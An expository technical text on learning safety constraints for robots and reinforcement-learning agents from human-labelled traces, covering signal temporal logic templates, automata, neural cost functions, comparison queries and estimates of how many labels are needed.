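# Learning safety constraints from human-labelled traces

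## What it means to learn a safety constraint from labels

A safety constraint, often called a safety specification, is a rule that classifies a system's behaviour as safe or unsafe. Engineers usually write such rules by hand, for instance that a vehicle must stay under a set speed. When nobody can write the rule down but someone can recognise a breach, an algorithm can learn the rule from labels instead. An expert marks each record of the system's behaviour as "safe" or "unsafe", and the algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those labels.

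Experts can struggle to write a safety rule for several reasons. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) considers a robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets. Anyone watching the camera image can see a spill, but engineers tend to write constraints as distances between objects, and a spill can't be reduced to a distance. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) points out that a rule against aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes would have to account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, and that people disagree about what counts as unsafe. Labels spare the designer from writing the long rule, but people still disagree, so the learned constraint depends on who does the labelling. Sometimes the expert knows the rule's form but not its threshold. For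 example, an operator may be sure that a machine can run too fast without knowing the speed at which it becomes dangerous.

### Traces, labels and candidate rules

A trace is the recorded sequence of states, and sometimes actions, from one run of a system. A delivery robot's trace might record its position, speed and load every tenth of a second. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and a rollout is a trace produced by running the current policy. The policy determines which situations appear in the rollouts. If a robot always drives slowly, an expert who sees only its rollouts never judges a fast one.

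A label is the expert's judgement of whether a trace is safe or unsafe. Yifru and Baheri (2024) fitted constraints for simulated robots in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a trace as safe only if every state in it is safe, so a single unsafe state makes the whole trace unsafe, and the label does not show which state it was.

The learner is the algorithm that fits the constraint, and it can return only rules from a fixed set called its hypothesis class. If the class contains only speed limits and the real danger is sharp braking, the learner cannot find the right constraint however many labels it gets. Learning consists of shrinking the version space, which is the set of rules in the class that agree with every label so far.

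Most published experiments do not use human labellers. Yifru and Baheri describe a human expert, but in their experiments a program labelled each trace by checking it against the true constraint, which the learner never saw. The labels from such a simulated expert are always correct, even in borderline cases. These experiments therefore show how well the fitting works with correct labels, but not how well it works when a person mislabels traces, for example because they are tired.

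### Writing rules in signal temporal logic

An algorithm that searches for a rule needs a precise language for expressing the candidates. A common choice is signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for describing how measured quantities behave over time. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced STL by adding comparisons between numbers to an older logic of timed events.

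"Speed always stays at or below c" becomes G(v ≤ c), where v is the speed and G ("globally") requires the bracketed condition to hold at every moment of the trace. "A delivery follows every pickup" becomes G(pickup → F deliver), where the arrow means "implies" and F ("finally") requires its condition to hold at some moment, now or later. Either operator can have a time window, so F[0,60] deliver requires a delivery within 60 seconds. In a later article, Maler and Ničković give an example that combines these operators, in which a signal's size must always stay under 6 and, after a trigger, must fall below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

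Small differences in a rule's wording can change which runs it allows. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses a pickup-and-delivery robot as its motivating case, in a simpler logic that has events but no measured quantities. The user wants a delivery after each pickup, with no other pickup in between. This rule is stricter than the obvious formula, G(pickup → F deliver). A run with two pickups in a row and then one delivery satisfies the formula, since a delivery follows each pickup, but the user rejects it. The user also rejects a run in which pickup and delivery happen at the same instant, which the formula permits because F means "now or later". The user here was a simulated expert, but a warehouse manager could plausibly give both verdicts immediately without being able to write either formula.

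Asking an expert to approve a formula written by an engineer seems to be an unreliable substitute for labels. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people sets of STL rules for a capture-the-flag game on a grid and asked whether every plan that satisfied the rules would win. Thirteen of the participants rated themselves familiar with formal methods. On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rule sets in the pool were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval, doing well on valid rule sets but mostly failing to notice when a rule set allowed a loss. Putting the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no detectable difference. The experiment did not test how well people label single traces, so it does not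 show that labelling works better.

### Templates and robustness

The set of all STL formulas is an enormous hypothesis class. A template narrows it by fixing a formula's structure and leaving blanks for the numbers. The literature calls this parametric STL, after *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties* (Asarin, Donzé and colleagues, 2012), which replaced the thresholds and time limits of STL formulas with parameters. In G(v ≤ c) the only blank is c. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic, 2020) gives an example with three blanks: for the first τ seconds, x stays below c₁ and y stays below c₂. Filling in 6, 1.7 and 2 turns the template into an ordinary formula. In its survey of earlier work, *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) distinguishes template methods from those that search for the structure as well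 as the numbers.

Raising c in the speed template G(v ≤ c) can only make the formula easier to satisfy, so a safe trace with a peak of 2.5 m/s shows that the limit is at least 2.5 m/s but doesn't rule out any higher limit. Asarin and colleagues had only traces that satisfied the rule, so they looked for the tightest parameter values that fitted them. A trace labelled unsafe gives an upper bound, because the limit must be below that trace's peak speed.

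Robustness measures by how much a trace satisfies or violates a formula, which helps in fitting the formula's numbers. It is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when the trace violates it. For a comparison such as v ≤ c, the robustness at one moment is the margin c − v. G takes the smallest margin over the trace, because the comparison must hold at every moment, and F takes the largest.

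If the speed limit is 3.2 m/s, a trace with speeds of 0.8, 1.9, 2.7, 3.0 and 2.2 m/s has margins of 2.4, 1.3, 0.5, 0.2 and 1.0. The trace satisfies G(v ≤ 3.2) with robustness 0.2, the smallest margin. If the fourth reading had been 3.5, the robustness would have been 3.2 − 3.5 = −0.3, a violation. For this template, robustness is always the limit minus the peak speed, so the other readings don't affect it.

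If the robustness is r, measurement errors smaller than r in size cannot change the verdict. Fainekos and Pappas proposed a measure of this kind for a related logic in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, and Donzé and Maler restate the result for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. In the example above, a speedometer error of 0.1 m/s cannot change the verdict, but an error of 0.3 m/s might. Robustness in this form is much less useful for the delivery rule. Coding events as +1 and −1 makes the robustness +1 or −1 too, so a delivery that arrives a second late scores the same as one that never arrives. Donzé and Maler define a separate time robustness for such cases.

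A label gives only the sign of a trace's robustness under the true constraint. A learner with a template can therefore try different numbers in it until the safe traces have positive robustness and the unsafe ones have negative robustness. Yifru and Baheri fit their template this way.

### The speed-limit example

A small example will help in following the later arguments. A vehicle's peak speed on any run lies between 0 and 10 m/s, and a trace is unsafe if its peak exceeds 3.2 m/s, a limit hidden from the learner. The learner receives the traces, their labels and the template G(v ≤ c), so its hypothesis class is every value of c from 0 to 10.

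Suppose the expert calls a trace with a peak of 2.5 safe and one with a peak of 4.0 unsafe. The version space is then every limit from 2.5 up to, but not including, 4.0. All of these limits fit the labels equally well. If the learner returns the midpoint, 3.25, it is slightly too lenient. If the unsafe trace had peaked at 3.7 instead, the learner would have returned 3.1, which is slightly too strict.

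### Missed violations and false alarms

Those two results are wrong in different ways. With a limit of 3.25, a run that peaks at 3.22 is a missed violation, an unsafe trace that the learned constraint classifies as safe. With a limit of 3.1, a run that peaks at 3.15 is a false alarm, a safe trace that the learned constraint classifies as unsafe. A missed violation can end in an accident, whereas a false alarm can reduce speed, cause an unnecessary stop, or eventually make the operator lose patience with the whole system.

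A constraint with several learned values can be too strict in one place and too loose in another, while a single speed limit can only be one or the other. In one of Yifru and Baheri's tasks, a robot had to stay between boundaries at −1.20 and 1.0, and the learner, working from a simulated expert's labels, put them at −0.93 and 1.064. With the learned boundaries, a run that reaches −1.1 and no further is a false alarm, and a run that reaches 1.03 is a missed violation.

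Accuracy, the share of traces that the constraint classifies correctly, counts missed violations and false alarms equally. If 20 of 1,000 traces are unsafe, a constraint that calls every trace safe is 98% accurate but misses every violation. A constraint that catches all 20 and wrongly flags 20 of the 980 safe traces is also 98% accurate, though it is more useful for keeping the vehicle safe.

Yifru and Baheri use a better measure, the average of the two error rates, each taken within its own group:

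balanced error = ½ × (false alarms ÷ safe traces + missed violations ÷ unsafe traces)

The constraint that calls everything safe now scores 50%, and the other about 1%. In the original, "positive" means safe, so a "false positive" is a missed violation. This score still doesn't distinguish a constraint that misses 10% of violations and raises no false alarms from one that misses nothing and flags 10% of safe traces, since both score 5%. It seems best to report both rates. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) does something similar for a robot arm, measuring how often the arm hits the forbidden object and, separately, how often it still touches a harmless one. The second rate helps identify a safeguard that avoids collisions only by keeping the arm away from everything.

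Even a perfect score on both rates applies only to the traces in the test. In Yifru and Baheri's speed task, with a simulated running robot, the true limit was 3.2096 and the learned one was 3.3521. The learned limit therefore misses every violation that peaks between those values. The measured error was still 0.0, so practically none of the test traces can have peaked in that gap. Mohammadinejad and colleagues also warn that a formula can classify the available traces accurately and still be too permissive. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) describes a learned formula that fails to prohibit the scenario the developer was worried about.

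### Using the constraint, and choosing what to label

Once learned, a constraint can set a cost limit during reinforcement learning, where an algorithm trains the policy to earn reward while keeping a separate cost within that limit. Yifru and Baheri assign a cost of 1 to each state that violates the constraint and set the limit at zero. The constraint can also serve as a runtime monitor, which checks each run and reports violations, or as a filter, which overrides the policy's action. Nakamura and colleagues built a filter that steps in when the robot is about to reach a state from which no action could prevent failure. This requires a model that predicts what happens next, as well as a constraint.

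In passive learning, the expert labels traces that were gathered without regard to what the learner already knows, for example from an archive of past runs. In active learning, the algorithm chooses the traces. Once the expert has labelled a peak of 4.0 m/s unsafe, a trace that peaks at 8 m/s adds nothing, because every limit still in the version space already rules it out. A passive learner will still have the expert label such traces, while an active one asks about a peak between 2.5 and 4.0 m/s. Roy and Huang apply the idea to whole formulas. Their learner takes two candidates that both fit the labels so far, constructs a trace on which they disagree, and asks the expert to label it. The run with two pickups and one delivery was one such trace. Active learning works only if someone can produce the trace the algorithm requests. This is easy in a simulator, but with a real vehicle it may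 mean deliberately driving at a speed not yet known to be safe.

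## Choosing the form of the constraint and the kind of feedback

Before an expert labels anything, whoever runs the labelling has to choose the form of the learned constraint and the question the expert will answer. The form limits which rules the learner can return, and the question affects how far each answer narrows them down and how long it takes the expert. The two choices depend on each other, because an answer precise enough to fit a speed limit may be far too vague to fit a neural network.

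### Three forms of constraint

A template suits a rule whose structure someone already knows. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, give the example of a car that learns how its owner likes to be driven. The unknowns are the longest journey time the owner will accept, T, and the smallest comfortable distance to another car, d. A single rejection doesn't bound either number. If the owner rejects an eight-minute drive that passed one metre from a parked car, then either T is below eight minutes or d is above one metre, and it takes further drives to find out which.

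Anyone who can read the template can read the learned constraint, but someone has to guess the template's structure first. Suppose an engineer chose G(v ≤ c), which requires speed v never to exceed c, but the real danger is sharp braking. If the expert labels a fast, smooth run safe and a slow run with a violent stop unsafe, no value of c fits both labels. The version space is then empty, which usefully shows that either the template or a label is wrong. But if all the fast runs in the archive ended in hard braking and none of the slow ones did, some speed limit would fit every label and nobody would notice the mistake.

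When nobody knows the structure, the learner can search for that as well. Shah and colleagues do this with finite automata, which are diagrams of states joined by arrows. Each event in a trace moves the automaton along one arrow, and the trace is acceptable if it finishes in an accepting state. In their example, a robot moves on a grid and, if it has been in water, must visit a dryer before it recharges. Three states are enough for this rule: dry, wet, and a permanent failure state that the robot enters by recharging while wet. A diagram this small is easy to check by eye. However, an automaton takes events as input, so someone first has to turn measured quantities such as speed into events.

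There are infinitely many automata, so the learner looks for the smallest one that agrees with the answers so far. Labels from a consistent expert can never rule out the whole class, because some automaton will always fit them, even if it does little more than memorise the traces. If the automaton keeps growing as labels come in, it may be doing this. Larger rules also take more answers to learn. In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, with a simulated expert, the hidden rule limited how many zeros could appear in a row. As the rule's automaton grew from three states to six, the average number of labels rose from 7.3 to 32.4. The learner also asked the expert to compare pairs of traces, and the average number of these questions rose from 3.1 to 34.6.

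A neural cost function needs neither a template nor a list of events. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, train a small network that takes the state and action at one moment and returns a cost. The cost of a trace is the sum

Ĉ = Σ γᵗ ĉ(sₜ, aₜ)

where ĉ is the network's cost at step t and γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. A total above zero counts as unsafe. Nobody has to name the dangerous quantity, so this form could suit cases like the spilled sweets.

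The network still assumes that danger adds up over time steps and that the cost of each step depends only on the state and action at that step. It could not learn the dryer rule unless the state recorded whether the robot was wet. Discounting also reduces the weight of later events, so at γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 counts for less than 1% of the same collision at the start. If the network can't express the true rule, training still produces a network, and nobody can find the fault by reading its weights. Finding it takes tests on fresh traces, and Li and colleagues' results show that a good accuracy score can hide a serious error.

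### What a verdict on the whole trace leaves open

In Yifru and Baheri's setting, one unsafe state makes the whole trace unsafe, so a "safe" label means that every state in the trace is safe, but an "unsafe" label doesn't show which states are unsafe or how many. A trace of five states has 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of safe and unsafe states. A "safe" label leaves only one of these possible, while an "unsafe" label leaves the other 31, or 2ⁿ − 1 for a trace of n states.

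A template may let the learner work out which moment made a trace unsafe. If the rule is G(v ≤ c), the fastest moment in an unsafe trace must have broken the limit. A neural cost function lacks this structure, so training can also assign cost to harmless moments. Li and colleagues compared their method with that of Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, which learns a cost of 0 or 1 for each state. In a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 20, Chirra and colleagues' method produced a policy whose true cost averaged 8.2, but the learned cost function estimated it at 89.5. The policy was so cautious that it earned a total reward of 5.8, against 23.5 for a policy trained on the true costs. Li and colleagues attribute this to the length of the traces on which the method received feedback. Chirra and colleagues had used feedback on individual states in their harder tasks.

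Labelling every step removes the ambiguity but takes much longer. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, timed a real person giving feedback on a car-racing game. Marking a single step as good, neutral or unsafe took 1.66 seconds on average, so the 49 labels needed for a clip took about 81 seconds. Choosing the better of two clips took 7.09 seconds. In about an hour, a person could label some 45 clips step by step or compare 500 pairs. Beyond the first 20 minutes, comparisons produced a higher-scoring driver than step labels did for the same amount of human time, but they did not clearly reduce how often it left the road. These timings come mainly from one person, and the experiment did not time a single safe-or-unsafe verdict on a whole clip.

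Judging short segments is a compromise between judging every step and judging the whole trace. If a 1,000-step trace is cut into 20 equal segments, the labeller gives 20 verdicts instead of 1,000, but an "unsafe" verdict could refer to any of the 50 steps in its segment. This works for collisions and speeding but works badly for rules about sequences, because a pickup in one segment and a missing delivery in the next may each look harmless.

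### Demonstrations

An expert can also demonstrate safe behaviour instead of judging it. Demonstrations are easy to get if an archive of good runs already exists. Like any set of safe traces, though, they bound the constraint from one side only. To get an upper bound on a speed limit, the learner must assume that the expert would have driven faster if that had been safe, and this assumption requires knowing the expert's goal.

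Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, give the learner the task's rewards and note that different sets of constraints can explain the same demonstrations. They criticise a common way of scoring whole traces, which estimates each step's probability of being safe by its resemblance to the demonstrations, then multiplies these probabilities. One unfamiliar step scored at 0.05 pulls the whole trace down to 0.05 or less, and even 100 steps scored at 0.99 each give only 0.37. An agent trained this way avoids anything the expert didn't do. Papadopoulos and Vouros instead value each action separately, so the agent can learn to return from doubtful states to familiar ones. Their method produces a policy but no explicit constraint, so it would not suit someone who needs a rule for checking other systems.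 An algorithm can also request a demonstration at a chosen point or accept a hint in plain words, as a later section describes.

### Comparisons rank traces but do not set the limit

In a comparison, the expert sees two traces and picks the better one. Shah and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people compared things more accurately than they labelled them. However, a comparison provides less information than labelling both traces. Labelling both leaves only one of the four possible combinations of labels, while the answer "A is better than B" excludes only the case where B is safe and A is unsafe.

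Comparisons alone can't show where safe behaviour ends. An expert who ranks runs with peak speeds of 1, 3, 5 and 7 m/s from safest to most dangerous gives the same ranking whether the limit is 2 or 6 m/s. A rule that calls every trace safe is consistent with every possible ranking, and so is a rule that calls every trace unsafe, so adding more comparisons can't eliminate either.

If 15 traces are already in order, the boundary between safe and unsafe ones can lie in 16 places, and four labels are enough to find it by repeatedly halving the range. Putting the traces in order from scratch takes at least 41 comparisons in the worst case. With the speed limit, the template already supplies the order, so comparisons add nothing. They are useful when the order isn't known, for example when one trace has a close pass and another has a long delay.

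Shah and colleagues combine the two kinds of answer through a condition they call membership-respecting preferences:

x ≼ y ⟹ φ(x) ≤ φ(y)

Here x ≼ y means the expert finds y at least as good as x, and φ is 1 for an acceptable trace and 0 for an unacceptable one. In other words, the expert never ranks an unsafe trace above a safe one. The learner can therefore use the ranking to infer labels from those it already has. Any trace the expert prefers to a safe one is also safe, and any trace ranked below an unsafe one is also unsafe.

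At each step, their algorithm takes two candidate rules that fit all the answers so far and finds a few traces on which they differ. From these it picks the most useful label to request and the most useful comparison, then chooses between them by weighing the effort each requires from the expert against the share of candidates likely to remain after the answer. If the expert keeps answering comparisons with "can't say", the algorithm shifts towards labels. Once one candidate remains, the algorithm submits it for a correctness check, which returns a counterexample if the rule is wrong. A program can do this check, but a person usually can't, so in practice testing has to replace it.

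All the experts in the experiments were simulated. In one set of tests, the hidden rules were the Tomita languages, seven small automata that are a standard benchmark for such algorithms. When a label was weighted eight times as heavily as a comparison, the average number of labels for the fifth automaton fell from 11.4 to 4.2, which took 9.1 comparisons. For the fourth it fell from 16.6 to 6.8, but this took 84.3 comparisons. For the first it fell only from 3.6 to 3.0.

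Whether these savings are worthwhile depends on how much more effort a label takes than a comparison. If each label counts as eight comparisons, adding comparisons reduced the total effort for the fifth automaton from about 91 to 43, but raised it slightly for the fourth, from 133 to 139, and from 150 to 176 for the seventh. If labels and comparisons take equal effort, adding comparisons increased the total for all seven automata. An expert has to watch two traces to compare them, so a label will rarely take eight times the effort unless the verdict is very hard to give. The main reason to mix in comparisons is therefore that people may make fewer mistakes with them, which these experiments did not test.

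### Comparisons with a neural cost function

Li and colleagues' method, preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL), learns a neural cost function from comparisons and safety labels together. It builds on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning scores into probabilities of winning a comparison:

P(expert prefers trace 1) = σ(Ĉ₂ − Ĉ₁), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If trace 1 has a cost of 1 and trace 2 a cost of 3, the model gives trace 1 a probability of σ(2), about 0.88, of being judged safer. Costs of 11 and 13 would give the same probability because only the difference counts, so comparisons alone still don't determine the limit. PbCRL fixes the zero point with safety labels, treating each one as a comparison with an imaginary trace exactly on the limit, whose cost is 0. The probability that a trace is safe is then σ(−Ĉ), where Ĉ is its estimated cost.

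The policy must keep its average cost over many runs at or below zero. This condition differs from the trace-by-trace rules discussed so far because a policy can meet it even when some of its runs are unsafe. The plain model estimates this average poorly because the network can fit the labels and comparisons by putting traces in the right order and on the right side of zero, without getting the size of their costs right. According to Li and colleagues, true costs usually have a long upper tail because one accident leads to others. For instance, a robot that hits an obstacle is likely to hit more.

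Suppose the limit on average cost is 20. Out of ten runs, eight have a true cost of 10 and two have a true cost of 70, so the average is 22, which exceeds the limit. A network might give the eight safe runs −0.5 each and the two unsafe runs 1.5 each. Every value has the correct sign, but the average is −0.1, so the policy appears to satisfy the constraint.

PbCRL corrects for this by adding a dead zone, a margin δ above zero. During training, the probability that a trace is unsafe becomes σ(Ĉ − δ) instead of σ(Ĉ), which pushes the costs of unsafe traces higher. If a dead zone of 1 raised the two unsafe runs from 1.5 to 2.5, the average would be +0.1, revealing the violation. Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone raises the learned cost of every unsafe trace under their training conditions, but not that it raises the cost by the right amount. In their tests, a δ of 2 made the policy too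 cautious. The algorithm therefore adjusts δ during policy training until the share of runs the network classifies as unsafe matches the share the expert labels unsafe.

On the navigation task with a limit of 20, the plain model led to a policy with a true average cost of 26.97, while PbCRL's policy averaged 18.50. The two cost functions were almost equally accurate at classifying traces, at 85% and 87%. On a harder task with a limit of 40, the plain model was slightly more accurate, at 82% against 80%, but its policy averaged 50.78 and PbCRL's averaged 37.51. Choosing by accuracy alone would therefore have selected the cost function whose policy exceeded the limit. The plain model's policy stayed just within the limit on one of the three walking and running tasks. A program with access to the true costs gave all the answers in these control tasks.

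PbCRL also moves most of the labelling to before the policy starts training. Of 20,000 queries, the simulated expert answered 18,000 in advance on stored traces and 2,000 on the policy's own rollouts. Experts can then do most of the work in one block instead of standing by throughout training. The total number of queries doesn't shrink, however, and answering them would take a person about 39 hours at seven seconds a comparison. The later labels are still necessary, because with stored data alone the policy's cost on the navigation task was 22.70, above the limit. The stored traces also came from an agent trained on the true costs. A real project would have no such agent, so its stored traces might work less well.

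### When preferences mix safety with other aims

Shah and colleagues' condition fails if the expert prefers a fast, dangerous run to a slow, safe one. Preference data from many people often mix safety with each person's goals for the system. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) study the case where people have different goals but agree on what is unsafe. They model each person's score for a trace as a personal reward at each step, minus a penalty K for every unsafe step.

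If K is large enough, everyone ranks every safe trace above every unsafe one. For traces of L steps, Lin and Brown prove that it is enough for K to exceed 2L times the largest personal reward. With 100 steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1, a K above 200 is enough, because two traces can differ by up to 200 in total personal reward. A single reward model trained on everyone's preferences with unlimited data will then also rank safe traces above unsafe ones. The condition is demanding because it means that no gain in personal reward could make up for one unsafe step.

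The same reward model also learns people's goals, and a large group's goals can dominate it. Lin and Brown derive a share of the data above which the model's ranking matches one group's exactly. This share is always at least half, and sometimes close to all of the data, but the model can become skewed well below that share. In one simulated task, the largest group supplied ten times as much data as the others and wanted a target speed of 0 instead of 5. The model still scored safe runs above unsafe ones, but it overrated slow runs, which would hamper any new task that needs speed.

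To get round this, Lin and Brown learn a set of skills from the preferences, each reflecting one kind of user, and train a second policy to switch between them for the new task. Since every skill should avoid what all users consider unsafe, the combination should avoid it too. Across six simulated tasks, the two versions of their method had average safety costs of 0.03 and 0.02, on a scale where a policy trained on the task alone scores 1.00. They earned 93% and 92% of the reward of a method given the true safety rule. A simpler method, which added the crowd's reward model to the new task's reward with equal weights, had a safety cost of 0.05 and earned 82% of that reward.

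One of Lin and Brown's baselines is more instructive for someone planning a new labelling effort. It used comparisons made on safety alone and reached a cost of 0.01 with no loss of reward on average. If the experts are still available, it seems better to ask them about safety separately than to disentangle it from their other preferences afterwards. Lin and Brown's method makes more sense for preference data that already exist. Like Papadopoulos and Vouros's method, it produces a policy but no rule that anyone could inspect. The annotators in these control tasks were also simulated, and were designed to share the same view of safety.

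### Asking for a reason

Kazantzidis and colleagues add a reason to each preference. A person first drives a car for about five minutes inside a simulator learned from recorded runs, where leaving the road does no harm. The program then shows the person pairs of clips from these drives and asks whether each clip is safe. It asks which clip is better only if both are safe.

Each answer gives the reward model a target probability that the first clip is better. If only the first clip is safe, the target is 1. If both are safe and the person prefers the first, it is 0.75. If both are unsafe, or the person has no preference, it is 0.5. A difference in safety therefore affects the model more than a difference in speed. If there are several hazards, the person names the most serious one, and a crash can count for more than a wheel on the grass.

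Asking for a reason raised the average time per answer only from 7.09 to 7.88 seconds. After 500 answers, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than with plain preferences. It also slowed down for bends and scored lower, though the drop in score was statistically significant against only one of the two plain versions. This is rare evidence from real human feedback, but it covers one game and very few people. The person gives a safety verdict on each clip, but the reward model learns only from the difference between clips, so it has no cut-off between safe and unsafe. Someone who needs a constraint could fit one directly to those verdicts.

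The table matches common situations to a form of constraint and a question for the expert.

| Situation | Form of constraint | What to ask | Evidence and main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The structure of the rule is known but its numbers are not | Template | A verdict on the whole trace | Yifru and Baheri, simulated expert. The real danger may lie outside the template. |
| The rule concerns the order of events | Automaton or formula with learned structure | Verdicts on whole traces, with comparisons if verdicts are slow or unreliable | Shah and colleagues, simulated expert. The number of answers grows quickly with the size of the rule. |
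| People can see the harm but can't name the quantity behind it | Neural cost function | Comparisons plus safety verdicts, on short segments where possible | Li and colleagues, simulated expert. Good accuracy can hide underestimated costs. |
| Experts care about speed or comfort as well as safety | Any of the three, fitted to the safety verdicts | Whether each trace is safe, then which is better | Kazantzidis and colleagues, real people, though they trained a reward model. The evidence comes from one driving game. |
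| Only old preference data with mixed aims exist | None; the result is a policy | Nothing new | Lin and Brown, simulated annotators. People may not agree on what is unsafe. |
| Safe expert runs exist and unsafe runs are unacceptable | Template with one-sided bounds, or a policy | Demonstrations, then verdicts on simulated runs near the edge | Papadopoulos and Vouros on learning a policy. Unfamiliar behaviour may be perfectly safe. |

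## Estimating how many labels are needed

Learning theory has formulas for calculating the number of labels needed from the size of the hypothesis class and the acceptable error. Multiplying that number by the time per label gives the expert time a project will need. The formulas here assume that the expert labels every trace correctly, and wrong labels increase the number needed.

### Random traces and a finite list of rules

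The simplest case is passive learning with a finite hypothesis class. An engineer draws m traces at random from the kind of runs the constraint will be used to check, the expert labels them, and the learner returns any rule that fits all the labels. A rule's error is the probability that it misclassifies a new trace from the same source, either by missing a violation or by raising a false alarm. The goal is an error of at most ε, and δ is the acceptable probability that the sampled traces lead to a rule with a larger error.

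Take a rule whose error is greater than ε. Each random trace has a probability above ε of exposing it, so the rule fits all m labels with a probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. If the class contains |H| rules, at most |H| of them are this bad, so the probability that any bad rule fits all the labels is below |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ. That is at most |H| × e^(−εm), because 1 − ε never exceeds e^(−ε). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the number of labels that is enough:

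m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

With this many labels, the version space very probably contains no bad rules, so the learner can return any rule in it.

Suppose ε and δ are both 0.05 and a template has one blank with 20 possible values. Both logarithms are then about 3.0, and the formula gives 20 × 6.0, or about 120 labels. A template with sixteen such blanks has 20¹⁶ possible fillings, more than 10²⁰, but the logarithm is only sixteen times larger, so the formula gives 1,019 labels. Each extra blank adds about 60 labels.

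The table shows the number of random labels for other error targets, with 20 values per blank and δ = 0.05.

| Blanks in the template | 5% error | 1% error | 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 600 | 5,992 |
| 4 | 300 | 1,498 | 14,979 |
| 16 | 1,019 | 5,093 | 50,928 |

Cutting the error to a fifth takes five times as many labels. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra labels. With one blank and a 5% error, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises the number of labels only from 120 to 199.

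When violations are rare, a 5% error target is far too loose. If one trace in 200 is unsafe, a rule that calls every trace safe has an error of only 0.5%. To guarantee by this formula that the learned rule misses no more than a tenth of violations, the engineer would have to set ε to a tenth of the violation rate, or 0.05%. The engineer would then need 11,983 labels for one blank and almost 102,000 for sixteen.

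The formula also requires independent traces. Cutting 50 long runs into 1,000 segments produces 1,000 labels, but segments from the same run share a driver, a road and the weather, so the learner gets less information from the 1,000 segments than it would from 1,000 separate runs.

The formula is of little use for neural cost functions. A small network with 10,000 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so the formula gives about 4.4 million labels for a 5% error. Li and colleagues' cost functions reached 80% to 87% accuracy with 20,000 answers from a simulated expert, far better than the formula would suggest. The formula allows for every possible setting of the weights, whereas training finds only some of them. For a network, it seems more sensible to label a pilot batch and see how quickly the error falls as the batch grows.

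### Limits on a continuous scale

In the speed-limit example, c can take any value from 0 to 10 m/s, so the class is infinite and the formula gives no answer, but a direct calculation does. Suppose the learner sets its limit at the peak speed of the fastest trace labelled safe. That limit can't be higher than the true limit of 3.2 m/s, so the learner never misses a violation. Its only mistakes are false alarms on runs that peak between its limit and 3.2 m/s.

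The error exceeds 1% only if none of the m random traces comes from the 1% of runs that peak just below the true limit. If peak speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 10 m/s, those runs peak between 3.1 and 3.2 m/s. The probability that no trace comes from them is 0.99ᵐ, which first falls below 0.05 at m = 299. For a 5% error, the same calculation gives 59 labels, about half the number the general formula gives for a single blank with 20 values.

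Unsafe traces have no effect on this learner's limit, so it can work even if violations are very rare. A learner that returned the highest limit consistent with the labels would instead err only by missing violations, and it would need many unsafe traces to bring the limit down. When a template is available and safe traces are plentiful, choosing the strictest limit that fits is a way to avoid missed violations without collecting many unsafe traces. This depends on the template being right, and a single unsafe run labelled safe by mistake would raise the limit.

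The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension extends this reasoning to other infinite classes. It is the largest number of traces that the class can label in every possible combination. For example, if two traces peak at 2 and 4 m/s, a speed limit can allow both, forbid both or forbid only the faster one, but it cannot forbid only the slower one. A template with only a speed limit therefore has VC dimension 1. If the template also has a limit on braking, a fast run with gentle braking and a slow run with hard braking can receive all four combinations of labels, so the dimension is at least 2.

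For a class of VC dimension d, a classical bound gives the number of random labels that is enough as the larger of (4/ε)log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε)log₂(13/ε). At ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is 1,284 labels for d = 1, although 59 were enough in the direct calculation. For d = 16 it is about 20,500, compared with 1,019 for the template with 20 values per blank. These numbers are far too high for planning because the bound must hold for every class of a given dimension. The bound is more useful for showing that the number grows in proportion to d and slightly faster than 1/ε.

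### Published results for temporal logic

In *Probabilistic Verification of Black-Box Systems*, Blohm (2025) works out VC dimensions for STL templates. A template that joins k thresholds with "and" and has no temporal operators has a VC dimension of at most k. The same limit applies if each threshold must hold throughout the trace, because the rule then only compares each quantity's most extreme value with its threshold.

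Blanks for times are harder to handle. Blohm constructs signals that switch between two values infinitely often as time approaches zero, and a template that checks the signal at one adjustable instant. For any number of these signals and any combination of verdicts, some choice of instant produces those verdicts. The VC dimension is therefore infinite even though the template has only one blank, so no number of labels on randomly drawn traces would guarantee a small error. Blohm avoids this problem by limiting how often a signal can change, and then derives a finite bound for every STL template.

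Real recordings always meet that condition. A one-minute trace with ten readings a second has only 600 instants to choose from, so each blank in the template that stands for a time adds about 128 labels to the number the finite-class formula gives at a 5% error. Blohm uses traces from a system, without expert labels, to find which rules will also hold for the system's future traces. The VC dimension depends only on the template and the signals, so an engineer can also use it for labelled traces.

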